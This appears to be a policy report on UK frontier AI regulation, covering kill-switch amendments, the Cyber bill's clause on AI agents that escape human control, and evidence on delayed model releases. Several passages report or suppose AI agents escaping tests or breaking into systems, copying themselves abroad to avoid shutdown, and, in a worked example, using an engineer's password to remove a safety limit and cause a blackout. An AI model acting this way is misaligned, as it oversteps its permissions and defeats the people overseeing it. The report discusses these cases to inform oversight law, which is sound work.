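| Committee report, November 2026 | Mainly frontier developers | Access, safety evidence, incident reports, halting deployment | The state; the report stresses that AISI is not a regulator |
| Lord Holmes's bill | AI in every sector | Principles, responsible officers, labelling | A new AI Authority, alongside existing regulators |
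| Lord Tarassenko's bill | Advanced AI systems | Testing and advice | AISI, as an independent statutory body |
| Tony Blair Institute | Frontier AI safety | Flexible requirements, introduced in stages | Not AISI, which would stay a technical body |
| ControlAI's briefing | Frontier models | Enforceable safety standards | AISI, as the regulator |
| ControlAI's draft bill | Superintelligence and its precursors | Bans, monitoring of computing power, prison sentences | Ministers and the criminal courts |
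| Shutdown amendments | Data centres and the AI systems in them | Emergency shutdown | Ministers |

### Emergency shutdown powers

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed one of the shutdown amendments to the Cyber bill in the Commons. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* reproduces the text, under which regulations could give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in it, during an "AI security or operational emergency". Ministers would have had to make those regulations before any shutdown power existed. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

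The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea of an AI kill switch in the Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, Press Association, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

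That is a good argument against relying on a switch, but it does not fully answer the proposal. Closing a British data centre would stop the copy of a runaway agent operating there, whatever happened abroad. The harder problems are that an agent might copy itself to another country before a minister could act, and that hospitals or banks might depend on the same data centre. Shutting down individual AI systems would cause less collateral damage, but officials would need to know which system to stop.

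The committee's proposed power to halt deployment would apply earlier, while a developer can still withhold its model. It would therefore prevent more harm than an emergency switch, at least for models whose developers obey British law.

### Duplication

Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied to the June debate, warned that a single AI regulator for legal services could duplicate existing work and create uncertainty. Lord Markham, who spoke last for the Conservatives, thought no single regulator could cover business, health, education, defence and the media.

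Both were responding to the idea of a law covering every sector. Duplication of EU law is a more relevant worry for a bill limited to frontier developers, because these companies already write safety documents for the European Commission. A bill could reduce the duplication by accepting those documents where they cover the same risks. That would also bring the two regimes closer without requiring Britain to copy the AI Act.

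Lord Young, another Conservative, feared that red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". A high threshold would exempt most start-ups, as the EU's computing threshold does. A small company that trained a frontier model would still be covered, but if it could pay for the training, it could probably afford to document its tests.

### AISI's standing with developers

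AISI has gained a great deal from cooperating with developers. Baroness Lloyd told peers that AISI had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Lord Tarassenko said AISI was the only government body outside America to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. The Tony Blair Institute fears that enforcement powers would threaten AISI's position as a trusted technical body, and developers may well be less frank with an institute that can fine them.

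The usual reply is to separate the tester from the regulator. In British aviation, one body investigates accidents and another enforces the rules, so that pilots and airlines can speak openly to investigators. An AI bill could do the same, but it would have to specify which findings AISI passes to the regulator. Developers would soon treat the two as a single body if AISI passed on everything, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator would have to repeat the tests, which few people are qualified to run.

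A workable compromise might be for AISI to keep routine findings confidential and have to report only serious dangers that a developer had failed to fix. ControlAI's plan to make AISI the regulator would avoid the need for a second team of experts, but would put developers' cooperation with AISI at greater risk.

SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the government agreed AI-specific legislation was necessary and promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the most powerful models. The government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. In June 2026 Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, was still asking when the consultation would begin.

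### Companies outside Britain

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself acknowledges that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. In October, however, the government added a clause on AI agents to the Cyber bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would allow the government to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Having sought that power, ministers can hardly argue that a frontier AI bill could not cover foreign companies.

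Britain could enforce a bill by fining companies with a London office or many British customers, and could expect to collect. It would struggle to collect from a Chinese developer that had neither and had published its weights, and a developer that disliked the rules might withhold a model. A bill would therefore bind the large American laboratories and Google DeepMind much more effectively than other developers. That limits its reach, though those are also the developers whose models AISI most wants to test early.

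Lord Young suggested writing shared AI rules into trade agreements instead, starting with the United States. Such an agreement could improve enforcement abroad, but it would give the US government a say in how strict the British rules were.

### A government bill

A government bill, which ministers would usually announce in a King's Speech, has large advantages. Ministers control most debating time in the Commons, Labour has a large majority there, and government lawyers can draft the text. The bill would also carry out a manifesto promise, and by convention the Lords does not reject such bills.

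The main obstacle is disagreement within the government. Breese reported in October that it was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Some peers want Parliament to prepare more carefully before legislating. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, proposed that a cross-party committee of both Houses take evidence on a draft bill. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock chaired on human embryology in the 1980s. That commission produced a lasting settlement, but Parliament did not pass the resulting law until 1990, six years after Warnock reported. A similar delay would take a frontier AI law into the 2030s.

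### Amendments and private members' bills

An amendment can move faster because it joins a bill already in Parliament, but it has to fit that bill's subject. A power over AI systems that threaten computer networks fits the Cyber bill, but rules on developers' liability or biological risks probably would not fit. Peers can add a clause against the government's wishes, since no party has a majority in the Lords, but the Commons can remove it. Amendments from opponents and backbenchers therefore serve mainly to put pressure on the government. About five weeks after rejecting the shutdown power, the government proposed its own clause on AI agents, although the summer's incidents had given it other reasons to act.

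A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. In the Commons, 20 MPs win priority in a ballot each session and compete for debating time on 13 Fridays. Opponents can keep talking until the time runs out, unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. A bill that starts in the Lords still needs an MP to take it up and then joins the queue for those Fridays. Lord Tarassenko's bill did not reach the Commons because it was not drawn in the Lords' own ballot.

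A private member's bill to create a new regulator would also need public funds, and only a minister can ask the Commons to authorise the spending. The government can therefore stop such a bill without voting against it. Private members' bills do sometimes become law, usually because ministers support them or at least make time for them. For frontier AI, a private member's bill is more useful as a draft that ministers could adopt than as a route to law.

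### The dates that matter

Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so the reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due by 18 January 2027. The government's reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights came six days late and defended sector regulators. The government could make the same defence in January, but *Guardrails for growth* recommends specific powers over developers, most of which that defence would not address. A commitment to consult on draft clauses would be the clearest sign of progress.

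The date of the next King's Speech is uncertain. Sessions of Parliament often last about a year, which would put the speech in spring 2027. But the previous session ran for 22 months, and another that long would delay the speech until about March 2028.

The difference could decide whether the bill passes before the August 2029 deadline for a general election. The Online Safety Act, another complicated law for technology companies, took 19 months from introduction to royal assent. At that pace, a bill introduced in June 2027 would become law in January 2029, while one introduced in March 2028 would miss the deadline. A short bill could move faster, but the Cyber bill, introduced in November 2025, was still before Parliament more than a year later. After the bill passed, ministers would also need time to set up a regulator and write the detailed rules.

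### Where the parties stand

Labour backbenchers want the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government has neither committed to this nor ruled it out. Lord Watson asked in June why it had dropped those rules in favour of a weaker approach. Baroness Alexander asked whether ministers would regulate models during development and require tests before deployment.

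Conservative spokesmen mostly defend the system their party left behind, in which AISI tests models and each regulator handles AI in its own field. In a Lords debate in January (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker defending that record warned that leaving companies to prepare for "potentially heavy-handed measures" would discourage growth. But the party is not united. Lord Harper would support a short law requiring existing regulators to follow common principles, Lord Holmes wants a new authority, and Lord Young opposes more regulation in Britain. Lord Markham accepted that some controls were necessary, including on AI that provides dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. That leaves some room for cross-party agreement on a narrow bill.

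The Liberal Democrats are the party most consistently in favour of a bill. Lord Clement-Jones called the missing bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation" and asked for a framework covering every sector. The party might therefore criticise a bill limited to frontier models as too narrow, but would have little reason to vote against it.

Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a bill could attract both Reform UK and Green voters, partly because the public dislikes how much power overseas billionaires have over AI. Even if that is true of voters, the two parties' leaders might oppose a particular bill, for example because it created a new regulator or was too weak.

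### What the polls can tell ministers

Lord Clement-Jones told peers that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. He added that 48% rejected lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries. He did not give the exact questions or the number of people polled, so the figures are better evidence of broad sympathy for regulation than of support for any particular bill.

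Even so, the gap between the two figures suggests that support for regulation depends on whether the question mentions a drawback. When the question raised competition with other countries, fewer than half clearly chose the stricter option, though some of the rest may have had no opinion. People who want an AI regulator may also be thinking of deepfakes or unfair hiring software, which a frontier AI bill would barely affect.

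Ministers therefore have little reason to fear that voters would punish them for regulating frontier developers. They may not expect much reward either, since people can support a regulator in a survey and still vote on taxes or hospital waiting times. A poll that asked people to choose between earlier access to new models and compulsory safety tests would be more useful to ministers, because a bill might involve a similar choice.

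## Does the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill regulate frontier AI by another route?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill regulates frontier AI only to a small extent. It protects the computer systems behind essential services such as electricity and hospitals. In October 2026 the government added a clause about AI agents that escape human control. The clause lets ministers make rules for incidents in which such an agent may have compromised a computer system, but creates no duties itself. Those rules would apply mainly to organisations that use agents. An American developer could also come under them if a regulator decided that an essential service depended on that developer, regardless of how capable its model was.

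### The bill before October

Britain has had cyber security rules for essential services since 2018, when it implemented an EU directive through the Network and Information Systems Regulations. Operators must secure their systems and report serious incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends these rules to more organisations, including large data centres. It also covers large and medium-sized companies that manage other firms' IT, because they have deep access to their customers' systems, as a speaker explained in the Lords debate in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. According to Freshfields' *UK plans major cyber security reforms*, the bill also covers companies that can control more than 300 megawatts of electricity demand through smart appliances such as car chargers.

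The government did not design these categories for AI developers. MPs raised the threat from AI agents at the bill's second reading in January, and Narayan (2026) replied in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* that such agents were a particular risk. But he pointed to AISI's expertise and organisations' own defences, and proposed no new rule.

Members of both Houses then tried to bring AI into the bill. In February Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, proposed that incident reports should identify new kinds of failure in autonomous machine-learning systems, even if somebody had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones later proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill covers. According to their explanatory statement (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network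 and Information Systems) Bill*), they wanted to find out whether the existing definition already included language models and agents, so developers were probably unsure too.

### The clause and its passage

The government tabled its clause on 19 October, a week after Narayan told Parliament that the government would consider strengthening the bill. The Lords agreed to the clause on 26 October at report stage, normally the last chance for peers to make substantial changes.

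The clause lets later regulations give ministers functions where the compromise of a system may stem from a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The word "may" is important because investigators often cannot tell at first whether an agent acted on its own or a person directed it, and they would need the power to collect evidence before they knew.

However, loss of control is different from misuse. A criminal who successfully directs an agent to attack a hospital has not lost control of it, so the bill's ordinary rules would apply. For this reason, the AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November would probably not have triggered the clause.

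Most of the summer's escapes would probably have been outside its scope too. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which is not a British essential service. After such an incident, the bill would still not require a developer to tell the British government. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. The clause would change that only for the incidents and organisations that the regulations cover.

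The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The Lords added the clause, so the Commons must also agree to it, and Labour's majority makes that likely.

Smith complained before the Lords vote that the debate on 26 October was likely to be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause. That somewhat overstates the problem, because the Commons still has a vote. But MPs usually spend little time on changes made by the Lords, and this clause arrived too late for the committee stages, when members go through a bill line by line. It should have had more scrutiny, given how much it leaves to ministers.

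### The four planned measures

The government plans to use the regulations for four purposes.

Security requirements would apply before anything went wrong. They might require an operator to limit which systems an agent can change, or to keep a way of stopping the agent that it cannot disable. The difficulty will be writing requirements that suit both a water company's scheduling assistant and an agent that controls part of the electricity grid.

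A duty to notify affected organisations would help contain an incident. An agent that has stolen passwords from one company may already be using them at another, and the second company cannot cancel them until it knows they were stolen. The Cabinet Office warned on 12 October that a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for, so notifying affected organisations within days might be too slow.

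Preserving evidence may be the most useful of the four. To establish why an agent misbehaved, investigators need its instructions, a record of its actions and the exact version of the model. An operator that restarts its systems to restore a service can easily destroy some of this evidence. But if the agent runs on a model hosted by an outside developer, part of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and a duty that bound only the operator would not preserve that part.

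Experts would then review incidents so that other organisations could learn from them. National reviews would be valuable because 12 regulators enforce the cyber rules, each for its own sector, and few can employ specialists in AI agents. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy expert, told MPs that Britain seemed to be letting regulators "choose their own adventure", which might confuse organisations that answer to more than one regulator. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are the obvious places to find reviewers, since both are already working on how to respond to such incidents.

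The Cabinet Office also promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. A rule requiring them to do so would go further than the AI Act. It is less clear whether the new clause would support such a rule where the agent had not compromised any system, so ministers might have to rely on the bill's more general powers to make regulations.

### Inspections and fines

The bill strengthens regulators' powers to inspect organisations, issue enforcement notices and recover the costs of supervision, as Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* explains. As introduced, it also capped fines for breaches of the updated 2018 rules at the higher of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the more serious ones, and the higher of £10 million or 2% of turnover for the rest.

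Regulations on agents could create similar powers. According to Smith, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, make them test their own models and punish those that refused. If ministers used the bill's higher limit, the figures would be:

| | Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | £2 billion | £80 million |
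| Frontier developer | £30 billion | £1.2 billion |

The AI Act's 3% limit would cap the same developer's fine at £900 million. Britain could therefore have a higher maximum fine than the EU while imposing far fewer duties on developers.

The regulations will also have to settle who carries out inspections, how serious an incident must be, how long organisations must keep evidence and what happens if they disagree with the experts' findings. The hardest question is probably when someone counts as having lost control of an agent. An agent that deletes a database because its instructions were careless has followed those instructions, but few people would say its owner was in control.

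### Can ministers regulate developers anywhere?

Smith claims that the clause covers AI companies anywhere in the world, while the government says in its factsheet that the clause is not a general framework for AI. Both are partly right, because Smith is describing what ministers might do with the power and the government is describing what they intend to do.

The bill's duties fall on "regulated persons", who include operators of essential services, certain digital and managed service providers, and suppliers that a regulator has designated as critical. Selling a model in Britain does not by itself put a developer in any of these groups. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have duties under the cyber rules because they are large cloud providers, but those duties concern the security of their cloud services.

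For a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, designation as a critical supplier is the likeliest route. Mondaq gives the central condition, which is that the supplier is likely to have a significant impact on the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. As introduced, the bill also required that:

- the company supplied goods or services directly to an organisation that the rules cover
- it relied on network and information systems to do so
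- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential service.

A developer that hosts the model behind a grid operator's control software might well meet these conditions. Being based in California would not obviously exempt it, since Britain's cyber rules already apply to foreign cloud companies with British customers. But if the grid operator used the model only to draft letters, an outage at the developer would not threaten the electricity supply, and the regulator would have no good reason to designate the developer.

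Many developers would also fail the direct supply test. An energy company often buys an agent from a software firm, which rents the model from a cloud provider. The regulator could more easily designate the software firm than the company that trained the model.

The developer of an open-weight model seems unlikely to become a critical supplier because an energy company or data centre uses the model, although Smith argues that even this developer could. A company that has downloaded the weights can run the model without any further service from the developer, so an incident on the developer's computers would not interrupt its use. It is also hard to call the developer a direct supplier if the company downloaded the weights from another website.

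In January Narayan told MPs that a regulator would also have to investigate, give notice and consult the businesses concerned before making a designation. He promised an "extremely high bar", but he was reassuring small companies, and a frontier developer could not count on the same leniency.

The government's October announcement suggests that it was thinking mainly of users. The Cabinet Office said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". The list did not mention developers.

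But a factsheet does not limit what a later minister can do. If the Act's wording allowed regulations requiring a designated developer to test its model, a future government could introduce them without a new bill. Smith is therefore right to worry about the breadth of the power, but wrong to suggest that it covers AI companies in general. A developer with no link to a British essential service would face little risk from it. The clause also does much less than the MPs proposed for a frontier AI law, as it gives AISI no general right to test models before release.

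### An electricity company loses control of an agent

Suppose a company that distributes electricity to two million homes uses an AI agent to reroute power around faults. The agent runs on a model that the company rents over the internet directly from an American developer. The agent uses an engineer's password to remove a safety limit that is blocking its task, and part of a city loses power.

The electricity company must alert its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre to the incident within 24 hours, and send a full report after 72 hours, according to CCUK (2026), a trade body for communications companies. Narayan described the first notice as "light-touch", since the company only has to say what kind of incident has occurred. The bill's general reporting rules would require all this even without the clause on agents.

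| Organisation | Must it report the blackout? | Can a regulator inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | Yes | Yes |
| American developer, not designated | No | Not under the ordinary rules |
| American developer, designated as a critical supplier | Possibly | Yes |

It is unclear whether a designated developer would have to report this incident, because the rules on critical suppliers mainly concern the supplier's own systems. In this example, the developer's computers worked normally throughout and the model did the damage on the customer's network, so the developer could argue that it had no incident to report.

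The new regulations could close that gap by requiring designated developers to report what their models do on customers' systems, or at least to hand over their records. If the regulations bound only the electricity company, it would have to rely on its contract with the developer for that evidence.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act would require the developer itself to report the incident to the AI Office if its model posed systemic risk and the disruption was serious and irreversible. This duty would apply whether or not the developer was a critical supplier to the electricity company.

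### Ordering a company to stop using a model

After such a blackout, ministers might first want to take the model off the network. Separate government amendments, published in August, would let them order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, restrict the use of its products, or disable and remove those already installed. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government adapted this power from the law it used to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks.

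This power could affect a frontier developer's British business without making the developer a regulated person. Ministers would give the order to the electricity company and could forbid it to discuss the order. They would not have to send the developer a copy, and the public notice would not have to name the supplier, so a developer might lose a customer without learning why.

Ministers could use the power only on national security grounds, and the government said it was especially concerned about suppliers with ties to hostile states. A Chinese model would therefore be a more likely target than an American one that had malfunctioned. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. A week later the government rejected a general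 emergency shutdown power, but the order to customers would let it do something similar one company at a time.

### From the clause to working rules

Once the bill becomes law, the government still has to consult industry and draft the regulations, and both Houses have to approve them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* confirms that consultation and secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under powers in an Act) will follow the clause.

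The consultation matters more than the final vote because Parliament normally cannot amend regulations and very rarely rejects them. Anyone who wants the rules to cover developers, or to exclude them, therefore has to persuade ministers before the draft reaches Parliament.

Peers had already objected to how much the bill leaves to ministers. An amendment from Lord Clement-Jones in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would have stopped ministers from using regulations to change how the government must consult on codes of practice and how Parliament scrutinises them. He was responding to a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines powers delegated to ministers.

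The rules are unlikely to take effect quickly. If the bill became law in early 2027 and the government consulted for three months, it would still have to consider the replies, write the regulations and schedule the votes, so the end of 2027 would be a fairly optimistic date. The government also has to write the bill's general security requirements for essential services, and might reasonably finish those before adding requirements for agents.

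## Would binding rules delay or block access to new models?

A British law similar to the EU's rules would probably not stop the leading developers from selling their newest models in Britain. They have sometimes delayed or withheld models in Europe, mostly because of data protection law, but this had become rare by early 2026. The AI Act's effect is harder to judge because the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August. AISI's early access to models for testing is at greater risk than public sales, since developers grant it voluntarily and do not make money from it.

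### The business secretary's argument

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that if Britain legislated, it might mean that it "lost access to the frontier models". He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release and said that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He added that Britain could not simply pass a law "and these risks will go away" (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

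British organisations mostly rent advanced AI from foreign companies, through subscriptions and cloud services. A developer that disliked a British rule could therefore decline to offer its next model in Britain. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds also argued Britain needs these models to deal with the risks of AI. The government has already used frontier models to find more than a thousand flaws in its departments' software, and it would presumably have found fewer with older models.

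Reynolds also said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. A further risk is that British companies might switch to Chinese open-weight models if American developers left. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes these models as easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. A badly designed law could therefore move British companies from models whose developers cooperate with AISI to models whose developers do not.

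Reynolds's claim that no country can pass such a law alone is true only of some laws. Britain cannot slow AI development worldwide, because no British statute would stop a laboratory in California or Beijing from training a model. But Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Reynolds in reply. It already does this for cars and medicines made abroad. Most of his committee's proposals would work this way. Reynolds and Byrne therefore disagree mainly about whether developers would accept the terms or leave.

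The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before their commercial release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and drug development, and wanted it to become an established requirement. She and Reynolds may disagree only about whether such testing should be compulsory, since the government hopes to agree with other countries on independent verification.

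### How often developers have held models back

The best evidence on delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and records whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all.

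| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% (about 41 of 375) | 7% (about 26 of 375) |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay in getting the top-ranked model | 71 days, for one model's web app | None |

The researchers counted 68 cases in total. This is about the sum of the EU and British figures, so they apparently counted a model twice if it was held back from both places.

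The last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of the index. The EU waited once, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and only for the consumer web app. European software companies could build products on the model from the same day as American companies.

The 11% rate measures how often developers held something back, not how much Europeans lost, since a minor model that arrived a week late would count the same as a major one that never arrived. The longest waits on record tend to involve consumer products built on models. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Meta's chatbots reached WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram users in the EU 18 months after those in the United States. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, arrived nine months late and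 in only eight member states.

Delays also became less common. The GovAI researchers found no publicly released model that a developer had delayed or withheld in the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026. They suggest this was because companies had become more commercial, with better compliance teams and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

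### Why developers held them back

The GovAI researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They attributed 56 of the 68 (82%) mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The cause of the other three was presumably unclear. They call these attributions tentative, and the cases attributed mainly to regulation may have had other causes too.

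This method relies partly on what companies choose to say. In 2024, for example, Euronews reported that Meta was keeping upgrades to its Llama models out of Europe and blaming the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company that is behind schedule might blame a regulator, and a company with a legal problem might keep quiet to avoid drawing attention to it, so the true number of regulatory delays could be lower or higher than 56.

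Data protection law appears to have been the main regulatory barrier, especially where developers trained models on personal data. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using such data, and text collected from the internet contains a lot of it. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models, perhaps because faces and voices can identify people. Meta's high rate may also be due to personal data, since it has wanted to train on its users' Facebook and Instagram posts.

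Britain kept a very similar data protection law after leaving the EU, yet it had fewer delays. The researchers think this is because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Language support may also explain part of the difference, since a model that works well only in English is ready for Britain before it is ready for most of the EU. But if the researchers are right, developers respond to how a regulator behaves as well as to what the law requires, so a British frontier AI law would cause fewer delays if the regulator published guidance before the duties began.

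A lack of AI legislation has not guaranteed access either. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI's video generator Sora, launched elsewhere in late 2024, was still unavailable in both the EU and Britain.

### What the study says about the AI Act

The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. This does not show that the Act is harmless, because their data had little chance of revealing an effect. GPAI providers' duties applied for only ten of the 96 months studied, and the Commission could not fine anyone until two months after the study period ended. In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, Figueiredo (2026) notes the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

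In the ten months from August 2025, developers had to document and test new models for the EU, and in the last five of those months they released every public model there without delay. They were apparently willing to accept these duties while nobody could enforce them. But a company that expected lenient treatment in 2026 might become more cautious after the Commission fines a competitor.

Comparing release dates in Europe and the United States also cannot reveal delays that affect both. If a developer spends an extra month testing a model to satisfy the Commission, then releases it everywhere on the same day, the EU rules have delayed the model by a month worldwide, but the study would record no delay. The study would also count a model as on time if the developer had weakened it or removed a feature before release to avoid legal trouble.

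Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, asked policymakers to treat delayed access as one factor when they design AI rules. That is a reason to write a British bill carefully, but it does not support Reynolds's stronger claim that a law might cut Britain off from frontier models, since the study found that Britain had never waited for the best model.

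### Releases since August 2026

Two cases show how difficult it is to tell whether the Commission's new powers have affected access.

The first concerns Anthropic. On 10 September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported a delay that seems to have affected EU authorities' own access to the model, not sales to European customers. The delay began about two months before the new powers took effect, so they cannot have caused all of it. They may have helped to end it, because the authorities got access within six weeks of the date when the Commission could start to compel it. But the two sides had been negotiating since the spring, so the timing may be a coincidence.

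The other case is Muse Wonder, which Meta described in October as a match for ChatGPT and Claude. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, which does not mean it had decided to withhold the model. Publishing the weights would affect how Meta must file in Europe, but a model as capable as Meta describes would very likely pose systemic risk and so miss the exemption for open models.

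Neither is a clear example of a company refusing to sell a new model in the EU because of the AI Act. But companies do not have to announce such decisions, and some may have quietly postponed a launch. Four months is also a short time to judge from, particularly since the Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings against any developer.

The most dramatic loss of access in 2026 followed a US government decision to restrict foreign nationals' use of two of the most capable American models. These were Claude Fable, which had been widely available, and Claude Mythos, which only selected organisations could use. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was covered, so it shut both models down worldwide for 18 days in June (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States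 (Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026).

Britain's restraint on AI law did not prevent this. The GovAI researchers concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee gave a similar warning about foreign powers in July. Reynolds could reply that a country so dependent on American decisions should avoid giving Washington another reason to restrict exports. That diplomatic argument is plausible, but it differs from the claim that companies would leave to escape the cost of British rules.

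### Would developers give up British customers?

A developer that leaves a market loses that revenue, which is why many companies that first held products back from the EU released them there later. Lagercrantz, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, gave Apple's AI features and OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode as examples. She expected most companies to find the European market too lucrative to stay out of.

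Britain has about 69 million people against the EU's 450 million, so it has less bargaining power. But a developer would compare its British revenue with the extra cost of British rules, and both could be small. If a company earned £1.2 billion a year in Britain and needed 50 more staff at £300,000 each to comply with a new law, the cost would be £15 million, or 1.25% of its British revenue. If it withheld its new model for 71 days and lost all its British customers in that time, it would forgo about £230 million. But most customers would keep paying for the older model, at least until a rival offered something better.

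The same £15 million would be 15% of revenue for a developer that earned only £100 million in Britain. Smaller developers would therefore be more likely to stay out of the British market, unless the law exempted them or accepted documents they had already written for the EU.

Binding rules could cost a company more than salaries, because a power to stop a release could hold up a product that the company had spent billions on. A company might also refuse terms it could afford to accept in a small market, to discourage larger countries from copying them. Reynolds's argument is strongest against a bill that made developers wait for British approval, because the EU does not require approval and each week of waiting would give competitors an advantage.

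Developers would find it much harder to refuse a bill close to the EU's rules, because most of the leading American ones have already signed the Code of Practice. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for third-party evaluators and for permission under competition law to coordinate on safety. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Europe had already put much of this into law.

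These companies could still object to a particular British regulator or deadline. But they would find it hard to explain why they could sell a model under a duty in the EU but not under the same duty in the UK. Meta is the most likely exception, because it refused to sign the Code and has held back a larger share of its models than the other three developers in the GovAI study.

Britain could lose an advantage by copying the EU, because some models have reached Britain that arrived late in the EU or not at all. In the study, about 41 releases were late or missing in the EU, compared with about 26 in Britain. That is a difference of about 15 over eight years, or roughly two a year. Most of that difference probably comes from data protection law, which a frontier AI bill would not change.

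The committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion of extra output each year over the next decade. If Britain always ran 71 days behind that path, annual output would be about £7.4 billion lower (£38 billion × 71 ÷ 365), which is an upper limit on the economic cost of delays. The real cost would be far smaller, because this calculation assumes that every new model arrives late and that older and rival models are no substitute. The committee also argues that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that agents escaping from tests have damaged that trust. If safety rules restored some of it, businesses might adopt AI faster even if a few models arrived late.

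### Early access for selected organisations and for AISI

Reynolds spoke of access to frontier models in general, but a British law would affect public sales, limited releases and testing differently.

| Type of access | Who gets the model | What a developer loses by refusing Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Any paying customer | All British revenue from the model |
| Limited release | Organisations the developer selects, such as security teams | A few customers |
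| Testing before release | AISI | Free expert testing and goodwill |

Limited releases became more important in 2026. The GovAI researchers list GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind as models that developers released only to trusted organisations. Their finding that public releases reached Europe on time does not cover these models. A developer could exclude British banks or hospitals from such a release and would lose little by doing so. Reynolds's warning is therefore more plausible for these models than for ordinary commercial ones. They include some of the models that defenders against cyberattacks most want.

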